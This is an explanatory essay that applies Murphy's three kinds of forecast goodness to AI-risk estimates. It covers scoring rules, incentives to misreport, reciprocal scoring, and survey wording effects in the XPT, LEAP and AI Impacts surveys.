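# Consistency, accuracy and decision value in forecasts of AI risk

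## What are the three ways in which a forecast can be good?

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm by some date. Most are probabilities, and they vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which participants estimated, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 or to cut the world's population below 5,000. The institute's account, written with Rose Hadshar, gives a median of 3% for 29 AI specialists and 0.38% for 88 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, left both groups' forecasts roughly unchanged.

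A forecast can be good in three ways. It is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, accurate if it is close to the truth, and valuable if it helps someone make a better decision. A forecast that is good in one of these ways may not be good in the others. For example, an expert could sincerely believe in 3% and be badly mistaken. Even if a forecast of 0.38% were accurate, a minister might divide her budget just as she would have without it.

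### Murphy's distinction

Weather forecasters also disagreed with one another, and with the people who used their forecasts, about what made a forecast good. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) attributed this to a lack of clarity about what "good" meant. He thought this confusion made forecasts harder to prepare and judge, and ultimately less useful.

He distinguished three types. *Consistency* is the match between a published forecast and the forecaster's best judgement. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and what then happens. *Value* is the benefit, financial or otherwise, that people gain by using the forecast to make decisions. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses the same distinction in its guide to checking forecasts, and *Wind Energy* (2013) treats it as equally valid for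 other predictions, such as those of wind farm output.

Each type of goodness requires different evidence. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, point out that consistency is the only type wholly under the forecaster's control, and that other people have difficulty checking it. They could not assess it in their own study of temperature forecasts. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) explains that the judgement exists only in the forecaster's mind, so nobody else can directly assess whether the forecast matches it. Quality can be assessed with a record of outcomes, but assessing value also requires knowledge of the users. Wilson explains in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* that weather affects people in different ways, so an analyst has to calculate the value separately for each of them.

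In Murphy's sense, a forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's belief, but in ordinary speech "consistency" often means coherence, the agreement of a set of probabilities with one another under the rules of probability. Someone who gives 3% to human extinction by 2100 and 2% to the death of at least a tenth of humanity by then is incoherent, since extinction would include the smaller disaster. She can still be consistent in Murphy's sense if she hasn't noticed the clash and has reported both beliefs faithfully. A consistent forecaster can also change her numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected a larger impact from AI than they had about nine months earlier. If their beliefs had moved as far as their numbers, the new forecasts were as consistent as the old ones.

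### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast states the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, instead of a yes or no. It can be checked only if the event is clearly stated. Wilson warns that nobody can verify a phrase like "chance of rain" unless the forecaster explains what "chance" means and names the place and the period. The simplest benchmark for a forecast is the base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the event happens. In a town where it rains one day in five, the base rate of rain is 20%.

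The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so closer to zero is better. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it stays dry.

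| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, no event | Log score, event happens | Log score, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −0.0001 |

The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters little for everyday weather forecasts but a lot for probabilities near zero. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance gets almost the same Brier score as one who gave it 1%, but a log score twice as bad. A forecaster who gave it exactly zero would get a log score of minus infinity.

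Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single forecast of 3% can't be called calibrated or uncalibrated on its own. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters can do this. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* cites work by Murphy and Robert Winkler, who found that it rained 70% of the time when forecasters put the chance of rain at 70%. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

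Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose it rains on 20 of 100 days in the town above. One forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain every day. He is perfectly calibrated, and his average Brier score is 0.16. A second forecaster gives 80% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them. She gives 5% on the other 80, and it rains on 4. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average score is 0.07 because she can tell wet days from dry ones. Her forecasts are more accurate, meaning that they are closer to the outcomes on average. They also have skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple baseline, since her score is less than half of what she would get by always forecasting the base rate. Quality in Murphy's sense covers all of these properties and several more.

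### How the three come apart

Suppose that a new forecaster moves to the town from a wet coast. Whenever clouds build over the hills, she believes that the chance of rain is 60%, and she publishes 60%. It rains on only one such day in five. Her forecasts are perfectly consistent because they match her beliefs, but they are inaccurate. Her average Brier score on those days is 0.32, twice as bad as that of a colleague who ignores the clouds and always forecasts the base rate.

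A forecast can also be accurate but of little value. The guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It also gives an example of the reverse, in which a model predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region and they occur, but not where the model placed them. Most standard scores would rate this forecast as poor, yet it could be very useful to whoever writes the public forecast.

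Deliberate exaggeration is a harder case, because it can help some users and harm others. CAWCR accepts that forecasters may be justified in over-forecasting an event that would be very costly to miss, such as fog at an airport, even if this causes many false alarms. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of morning fog but publishes 40%. An airline dispatcher who habitually ignores any probability under 30% loads spare fuel. Diverting an airliner is so expensive that the fuel was worth loading even at 10%, so the exaggeration has helped him. A flying school that reads the same forecast cancels its morning lessons. It also uses a 30% threshold, but sensibly, because fog does little more than delay its start. Had the forecaster published 10%, the school would have kept its lessons. If the forecaster's belief was sound, the school now cancels on ten mornings for every one that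 turns out foggy.

The forecaster's accuracy also suffers, as her average Brier score on such mornings doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. The dispatcher gains only because his threshold was wrong for his own costs. With the right threshold, he would have done just as well with the true figure. An AI researcher who believes the risk is 1% but publishes 10%, expecting ministers to ignore small numbers, is in the same position as the fog forecaster. The inflated figure will lead some readers to take a precaution they should have taken anyway, and others to give up something worth having.

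The three types are distinct but not independent. Murphy showed by example that the level of consistency directly affects both quality and value. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes his view that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency", which generally does the greatest possible damage to both quality and value. A simple example partly supports this view. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain but announces "rain tomorrow" has in effect forecast 100%. If her belief is well calibrated, her average Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, and a farmer who would harvest at 70% but not at 100% can no longer tell which kind of day it is. The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe.

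Quality and value are less closely linked. Murphy reported that value does not rise in proportion to quality, and may fall as quality improves if quality is measured too narrowly. Brooks and Doswell illustrate the problem with two forecasters who each make ten temperature forecasts. One is off by one degree every time, while the other is right nine times and off by ten degrees once. Both have an average error of one degree. Brooks and Doswell think most users would do better with the first forecaster, since few people notice a single degree, but they add that it may matter a great deal to someone driving in rain near freezing point.

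### The forecasters and their surveys

The two groups that disagreed about extinction were selected on different grounds. Domain experts were chosen for their knowledge of a subject, such as AI research or AI policy, whatever their record as forecasters. According to the tournament report, as quoted by a reader in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Superforecasters earned the name by scoring in the top 2% of participants in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that tested volunteers on questions about world events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that they typically stayed in that top group. Their record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics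 and economics.

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants from both groups. They forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease and answered dozens of shorter-range questions, first alone and then in teams that exchanged written arguments. The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected AI forecasts since June 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it surveys 339 experts (computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public every month.

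The 3% and the 0.38% are therefore opinions from 2022, and the 0.38% should not be taken as what superforecasters believe today. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, in which experts and superforecasters both thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so the new figures do not replace the old ones.

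### Two differences between weather and AI risk

Murphy's three types of goodness apply to AI forecasts with little difficulty, but the conditions that make them usable in meteorology hold less well for AI. Two differences between the fields matter most.

Weather forecasters find out every day how they did. Brooks and Doswell could check 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City from just two years, and they found that the local office was within five degrees Fahrenheit 87% of the time. *How generalizable is good judgment?* reports that experts predict better where feedback is regular and clear and they have repeated chances to learn, and it lists meteorologists as well calibrated for that reason. Forecasters of AI risk get some feedback on smaller questions. The Forecasting Research Institute scored XPT participants on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.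 But Hadshar notes that nobody will know for many decades which group was closer on extinction by 2100.

The other difference from weather forecasting is that a forecast of AI risk can change the outcome it predicts. A hurricane warning may empty a town, but it doesn't alter the hurricane, which is what the forecaster is scored on. Deaths from AI depend partly on how people respond to the danger, so a forecast of them has to include that response. Participants in the XPT disagreed about what it would be. Some held that governments would regulate AI successfully, or that people would see the risk and refuse to hand it critical systems. Others expected regulation to fail and the push for efficiency to outweigh caution. If a published forecast of 3% leads governments to act, and their rules keep people safe until 2100, the forecast will look too high, even though it may have been a fair estimate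 of the danger without the rules. We could judge it only if we knew whether the forecasters had already allowed for those rules.

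## Do forecasters have reason to report what they believe about AI risk?

The 3% and 0.38% forecasts are consistent in Murphy's sense only if the forecasters reported what they believed. We can't check this directly, but we can examine what a forecaster would gain or lose by reporting a different number. Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs about whether it will rain tomorrow, but this reward is much weaker for rare catastrophes and absent for human extinction.

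### How much honesty is worth

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports r. If the event happens, which she thinks has probability p, her Brier score will be (1 − r)². If it doesn't, her score will be r². Her expected score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on her belief, so no choice of report can change it. The second is zero if she reports p and positive if she reports anything else. She therefore does best by reporting her belief, and loses (r − p)² if she misreports it.

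The expected loss from misreporting is the square of the difference between what a forecaster believes and what she reports, so it is very small when both numbers are small. Someone who believes 60% and reports 40% loses 0.04. Someone who believes 3%, like the median AI specialist in the XPT, and reports the superforecasters' 0.38% loses only about 0.0007. If a tournament paid $1,000 for each point of Brier score, these misreports would cost $40 and 69 cents on average. But the second forecaster reports only about an eighth of the risk she believes there is, which could matter a great deal to someone setting a safety budget.

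With the log score, the expected loss from misreporting is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This is also zero only when r = p, but it depends on the ratio between belief and report, so it stays substantial for small probabilities.

| Belief | Report | Expected loss, Brier score | Expected loss, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.081 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 0.0007 | 0.036 |
| 3% | 10% | 0.0049 | 0.037 |
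| 0.38% | 3% | 0.0007 | 0.019 |

The two scores use different scales, so penalties are comparable only within a column. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for reporting a 3% belief as 0.38% is less than a fiftieth of the penalty for reporting a 60% belief as 40%. Under the log score, it is almost half. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log-based scoring for tournaments on existential risk partly for this reason.

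The last row of the table shows that, under the log score, a forecaster who believes 0.38% but reports 3% loses about half as much on average as one who believes 3% but reports 0.38%. If a forecaster is unsure of her estimate and finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, she still gets the best expected score by reporting their mean, 3.4%, under both the log and Brier scores. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore go too far when they argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that the log score's asymmetry means an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But the mean can be far above the median, and they add in a footnote that what we ordinarily call her belief may be closer to the median, here 0.1%. Two people with identical doubts could honestly report 3.4% and 0.1%, and it isn't obvious which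 of them has given her best judgement.

The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score, but contests often award prizes by rank. Suppose 100 entrants in a one-question contest all believe the event has a 3% chance, and the best Brier score wins the prize. If they all report 3%, they split the prize. If one of them reports 2% instead, she wins outright if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 97% likely, and her expected score worsens by only 0.0001. This strategy is harder to use over many questions, but a forecaster who has to beat everyone else still has a reason to report forecasts that differ from theirs.

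### Questions that nobody can score in time

A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score it. If a forecaster reports a probability r of extinction and humanity survives, her Brier score is r², which is best at r = 0 whatever she believes. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore report that extinction was impossible. The log score has the same problem, because its infinite penalty for a forecast of zero applies only if extinction happens.

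Survivors could score forecasts of smaller disasters, but perhaps not for decades. Most of the XPT's participants will be dead by 2100. At an interest rate of 3%, a reward 78 years away is worth about a tenth of its face value, even to someone who expects to collect it. The 69 cents at stake in the example above would be worth about 7 cents.

Delay may affect what people believe as well as what they report. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite Tetlock's earlier finding that accuracy fell fastest among experts who reasoned from one big theory and made five-year forecasts in their own field. He thought slow feedback had emboldened them. In the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when an embarrassing result was further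 off. If so, their judgement suffered, but they may still have been consistent, because someone who has talked herself into 20% and reports 20% is reporting what she believes. The same pattern would appear if these participants simply expected the danger to arrive late.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone makes a forecast, and the organiser finds each team's median. Each forecaster's prize shrinks as the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median grows. She can learn her score on a question about 2100 within days.

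The hope is that the best way to predict careful, unbiased people is to work out the right answer. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters, with weight π. Her best report is

[α × (her estimate of the truth) + π × (her estimate of the others' average)] / (α + π)

If a forecaster expects the other team to be right on average, her own estimate matches the one she expects from them, so she reports what she believes, however she weighs the truth against the prize. If she expects them to be wrong, she has a reason to move her report toward their estimate. Suppose she believes the risk is 3% but expects the other team to settle on 0.5%. She should report 1.75% if she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and 0.5% if she cares only about the prize.

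Forecasters could also agree on an answer without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win only if their answers match. They can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable, because once the others have settled on it, nobody gains by giving a different one. The proposed solution is to include at least one person whom the others know to be diligent. The others then have to do the modelling too, since that is the only way to match her answer.

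The method therefore needs forecasters who work hard, don't collude, and don't think the other team is biased. They also must not believe they have information the other team lacks, or they will be tempted to leave it out of their forecasts. Large teams help with this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is about 0.5%.

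Karger and colleagues tested the accuracy of reciprocal scoring on ten questions about the end of June 2021, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, and another, the reciprocal scoring group, for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. The third group was told that its forecasts wouldn't be scored. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median participant got −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no scoring. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring on a second measure, which used each participant's whole range of estimates. So rewarding people for predicting the panel's forecasts produced about as much accuracy as rewarding them for predicting the outcomes, at least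 when there was plenty of evidence and the panel was accurate. The unscored group's worse result doesn't necessarily mean that its members were dishonest, since they also spent less time on the survey.

A second study applied reciprocal scoring to questions that nobody could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Covid-19 deaths each of 13 American policies would prevent if the government adopted it immediately. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The study could not compare reciprocal scoring with traditional scoring, because the policies were hypothetical, although Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a setting in which reciprocal scoring did as well. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support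 to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy. Agreement between the teams also did not guarantee accuracy. Their combined median forecast for total American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was almost 379,000.

In an anonymous survey after this second study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated the average difference at about 15%. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it might be wrong. Four had suspected the other team of bias, and three had thought they knew something the other team didn't. Over a third of the forecasters therefore responded to the prize in the way the method is meant to prevent. But a 15% shift would turn a 3% forecast into about 2.6% or 3.5%, a change far smaller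 than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

### Reciprocal scoring and AI risk

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. Asking people for both their own forecast and a prediction of everyone else's lets them compete for the prediction bonus without distorting their own forecast. But that bonus doesn't reward them for reporting their own beliefs honestly.

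Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, while strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. This does not necessarily mean that the lower estimates deserve more trust, because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants in the tournament gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could predict the group well just by assuming that others agreed with her.

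The method's assumptions may not hold for AI risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that "the unknowability of priors is critical", meaning that forecasters must not be able to guess the other team's answer from its members' known leanings. But anyone who follows the debate about AI knows that specialists tend to give higher estimates than superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether more work brings a forecaster closer to the truth, and whether she has no easier way to predict her peers. They think there is too little evidence about AI extinction for work to help much. And now that the XPT has published its medians, a forecaster in a new tournament could start from 3% or 0.38%, adjust a little for recent news, and expect to be close to everyone else. If forecasters did this, their estimates would converge even if they had learned nothing about AI.

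Convergence alone would not confirm this prediction about future tournaments, because a forecaster who hears that 88 superforecasters had a median of 0.38% may sincerely change her mind. The problem also predates the XPT. The 2022 proposal by Karger and colleagues would have had participants compare their estimates with prominent experts' estimates, including those in Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. A fairer test would be to randomly vary how much new participants earn for matching their peers. If higher prizes pulled their own stated forecasts towards the published medians, the prizes would be distorting the answers.

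### Other motives to shade a forecast

A weak reward for honesty does no harm unless forecasters also have a reason to report something they don't believe. People have suggested several such reasons besides prizes, but they support them mostly with argument rather than empirical evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that stating a high "p(doom)", or probability of disaster from AI, has become a way to signal identity and commitment in the AI safety community, but they don't measure this. Group loyalty could also lower forecasts, since a superforecaster may have a reputation for resisting dramatic predictions. In a discussion of the XPT's announcement, one commenter wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. Few participants changed their minds, which is consistent with both loyalty and sincere disagreement.

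Some forecasters may deliberately exaggerate a risk as a warning. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock hypothesize that people who see a threat as imminent will be the most willing to overestimate it on purpose and to insist that the inflated figures are their true beliefs. These researchers would rather educate policymakers who ignore small risks than distort the forecasts. A forecaster who fears panic or heavy-handed regulation has a motive instead to publish a number too low to alarm anyone.

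Fear of looking alarmist would also lower forecasts. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% might say 1% if her colleagues think talk of extinction is unserious. But what sounds alarmist depends on the audience. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Among people who consider 15% low, a researcher who believes the risk is 1% might feel pressure to report a higher number.

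Commercial interest is just as hard to correct for. An AI company's employee might understate the risk to avoid frightening customers or inviting regulation. She might also overstate it to make the company's product sound powerful, or to encourage strict rules that would burden smaller rivals. Knowing where she works gives us a reason to be careful with her forecast, but we still don't know whether to raise or lower it.

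Rewarding forecasters for persuasion also tempts them to exaggerate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock worry about a team that exaggerates climate dangers to win support for a carbon tax. They propose crediting an argument only if it makes other people's forecasts more accurate. This works for questions that resolve soon, but it would not penalize an exaggerated argument about extinction by 2100.

### How a gap between belief and report might show

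Researchers could randomly assign experts to answer the same question either anonymously or under their own names. If the anonymous answers were higher on average, fear of looking alarmist would be a likely explanation. If they were lower, the named experts might be signalling or issuing a warning. The comparison would measure how an audience affects the group's answers, but it wouldn't identify which individuals had altered their forecasts. The anonymous answers might still not be honest, since an anonymous expert can also want to influence the published average. Both groups would need to see identical wording, because small changes in wording can greatly alter answers about tiny probabilities. One XPT participant remembered his teammates as mostly anonymous usernames, so the tournament's forecasts may have been less exposed to this pressure than estimates given in interviews.

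If a forecaster is asked the same question repeatedly and her answer changes a lot without any news, she may not have a settled belief to report. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A steady answer is only weak evidence that a forecaster is reporting what she believes, because she could just as easily be repeating a public position.

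Asking people in advance what would change their minds is more revealing. Karger described a later project with 22 people from two camps, one that put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and another that put it at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and barely converged. But the sceptics said their estimate would rise to about 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If an evaluator does reach that conclusion, researchers can ask the sceptics again. A sceptic who stays at 0.1% will have to explain what has changed since she said her estimate would rise. She may have a good answer, so staying at 0.1% would be a reason to question her but wouldn't prove that she had been insincere.

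Bets attach a cost to misreporting, but a bet on extinction has to pay the pessimist first. Suppose a sceptic gives her $100 now, and she repays him at a later date if humanity survives. Leaving interest aside, she breaks even by repaying 100/(1 − p) dollars, where p is the probability she gives to extinction before that date. She should therefore be willing to repay up to $200 if p is 50%, $103.09 if it is 3%, and $100.38 if it is 0.38%. The last two amounts differ by $2.71, which is less than one year's interest on $100 at 3%, so a bet could expose someone who claims 50% without believing it, but could hardly distinguish someone who believes 3% from someone who believes 0.38%.

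Personal choices have the same limitation. If someone thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the next ten years but pays heavily into a pension she can't touch for thirty, we might doubt her forecast, though she could be saving in case she survives. Someone who puts the risk at 3% by 2100 should save much like anyone else. Leaving a well-paid job to work on AI safety is a more costly signal, but it depends on a person's values as well as her forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% might leave, while someone who puts it at 3% might not.

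## Do the published numbers record the judgement the forecaster made?

Murphy's test of consistency compares a forecaster's judgement with the published forecast, so a forecast can fail it even if the forecaster is honest. Most estimates of AI risk reach the public through a survey. Someone other than the respondents writes the question and chooses the scale, and a researcher then combines the answers and describes the result in a sentence or two. The meaning of the number can change at any of these steps.

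### A vote share reported as a probability

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the "rapid progress" scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The "moderate progress" scenario lies in between. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

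The institute published these figures in November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), but presented them as probabilities, so the average expert appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated the claim, saying that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

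A share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. Suppose a LEAP panelist thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, she expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects a share b to choose "rapid" anyway, since people can read the scenarios differently. The share she should expect is

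s = pa + (1 − p)b

We can calculate her probability from her answer with p = (s − b)/(a − b), but only if we know a and b. The table shows what an answer of 23% could mean.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Her probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Her answer is sure to equal her probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. This calculation also assumes that she reports the average of the possible results, which is the best strategy under the squared-error scoring that LEAP uses. If she instead reported the most likely result, then in the second row she would answer 10% whether she gave rapid progress a 1% or a 40% chance.

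Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the error. Bouchard first objected that the report had left out the words "best matching", since a panelist could pick "rapid" as the closest of three descriptions without expecting everything in it to come true. One of the report's authors agreed to restore the words. Bouchard then pointed out that the institute had never asked for a probability. A blogger who writes as titotal worked through the arithmetic and raised the problem with the institute's staff. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its own forum post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

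The institute asked about the panel so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panelists' votes. Reciprocal scoring relies on other people's answers for a similar reason. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's results, and the question was only one of 18. But correcting the wording cannot recover probabilities that nobody collected. It may not give us reliable vote shares either, because the question was three and a half pages long and at least one respondent later said he had misread it. Titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probability as well as a forecast of the vote, which would have avoided the problem but made the survey longer.

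A LEAP question from spring 2026 also depends on the panel's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and for the year in which they will agree, if they ever do. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. By asking for a probability, the institute avoided repeating its earlier mistake. The experts' median answers were a probability of 80% and the year 2050.

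The heading over these results is less precise. It states that most experts think AGI will arrive this century, and gives 2050 as their median date. It omits the panel's vote and the fact that 2050 is the median year only if the vote goes that way. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of a majority by 2050 at 80% × 50% = 40%. Judging by the experts' later dates, that person would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

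People also attach numbers to the wrong question when they quote from memory. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger told Rodriguez he thought the XPT's estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are the tournament's estimates of extinction from any cause, and its estimates for AI are the 3% and 0.38% given earlier.

### Wording and scale

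The wording of a question can change the answer even if everyone reads it as its writer intended. The best evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which randomly assigned respondents different versions of the same question. In one question, it asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the probability that this would happen by certain fixed years, while the others were given fixed probabilities and named the year by which each would be reached.

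The 2023 survey gave some people fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years. These are two ways of describing the same belief, so the answers should agree. But the first group put the 50% point 34 years away, at about 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, at about 2040. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) combined the two groups' answers and reported 2047, a date neither version had produced. The 2016 survey had shown the same effect, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that its researchers averaged the two versions because there was no clear guidance on which was more accurate.

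Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made a bigger difference. Other respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, the forecast for occupations should have been no later than the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause. It may reflect more than the change of one word, because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

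The surveys also used different versions of the question about extinction. In a preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported answers to three versions, each given to different people. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so none measures extinction alone.

| Stated cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
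| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so destruction through loss of control can't be more likely than destruction by AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine. The doubling exaggerates the shift in answers, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three versions, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged only from 41% to 51%, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

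These results are now useful mainly as evidence about wording, because three years of AI progress may have changed what researchers expect. AI Impacts has run a later survey, and Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

The largest known effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from this sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn baby will become US president, and then asked them to fill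 in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270.

It is hard to say which answer was closer to what these people believed. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1%, because it looks small on a scale from 0 to 100. After reading about lightning and presidents, the same person might write 1 in 10 million, because she takes the examples as a guide to how people express small chances. She may have no more precise belief than "very unlikely". The institute also added the examples and replaced percentages with odds at the same time, so separating the two effects would require four groups, with and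 without examples on each scale.

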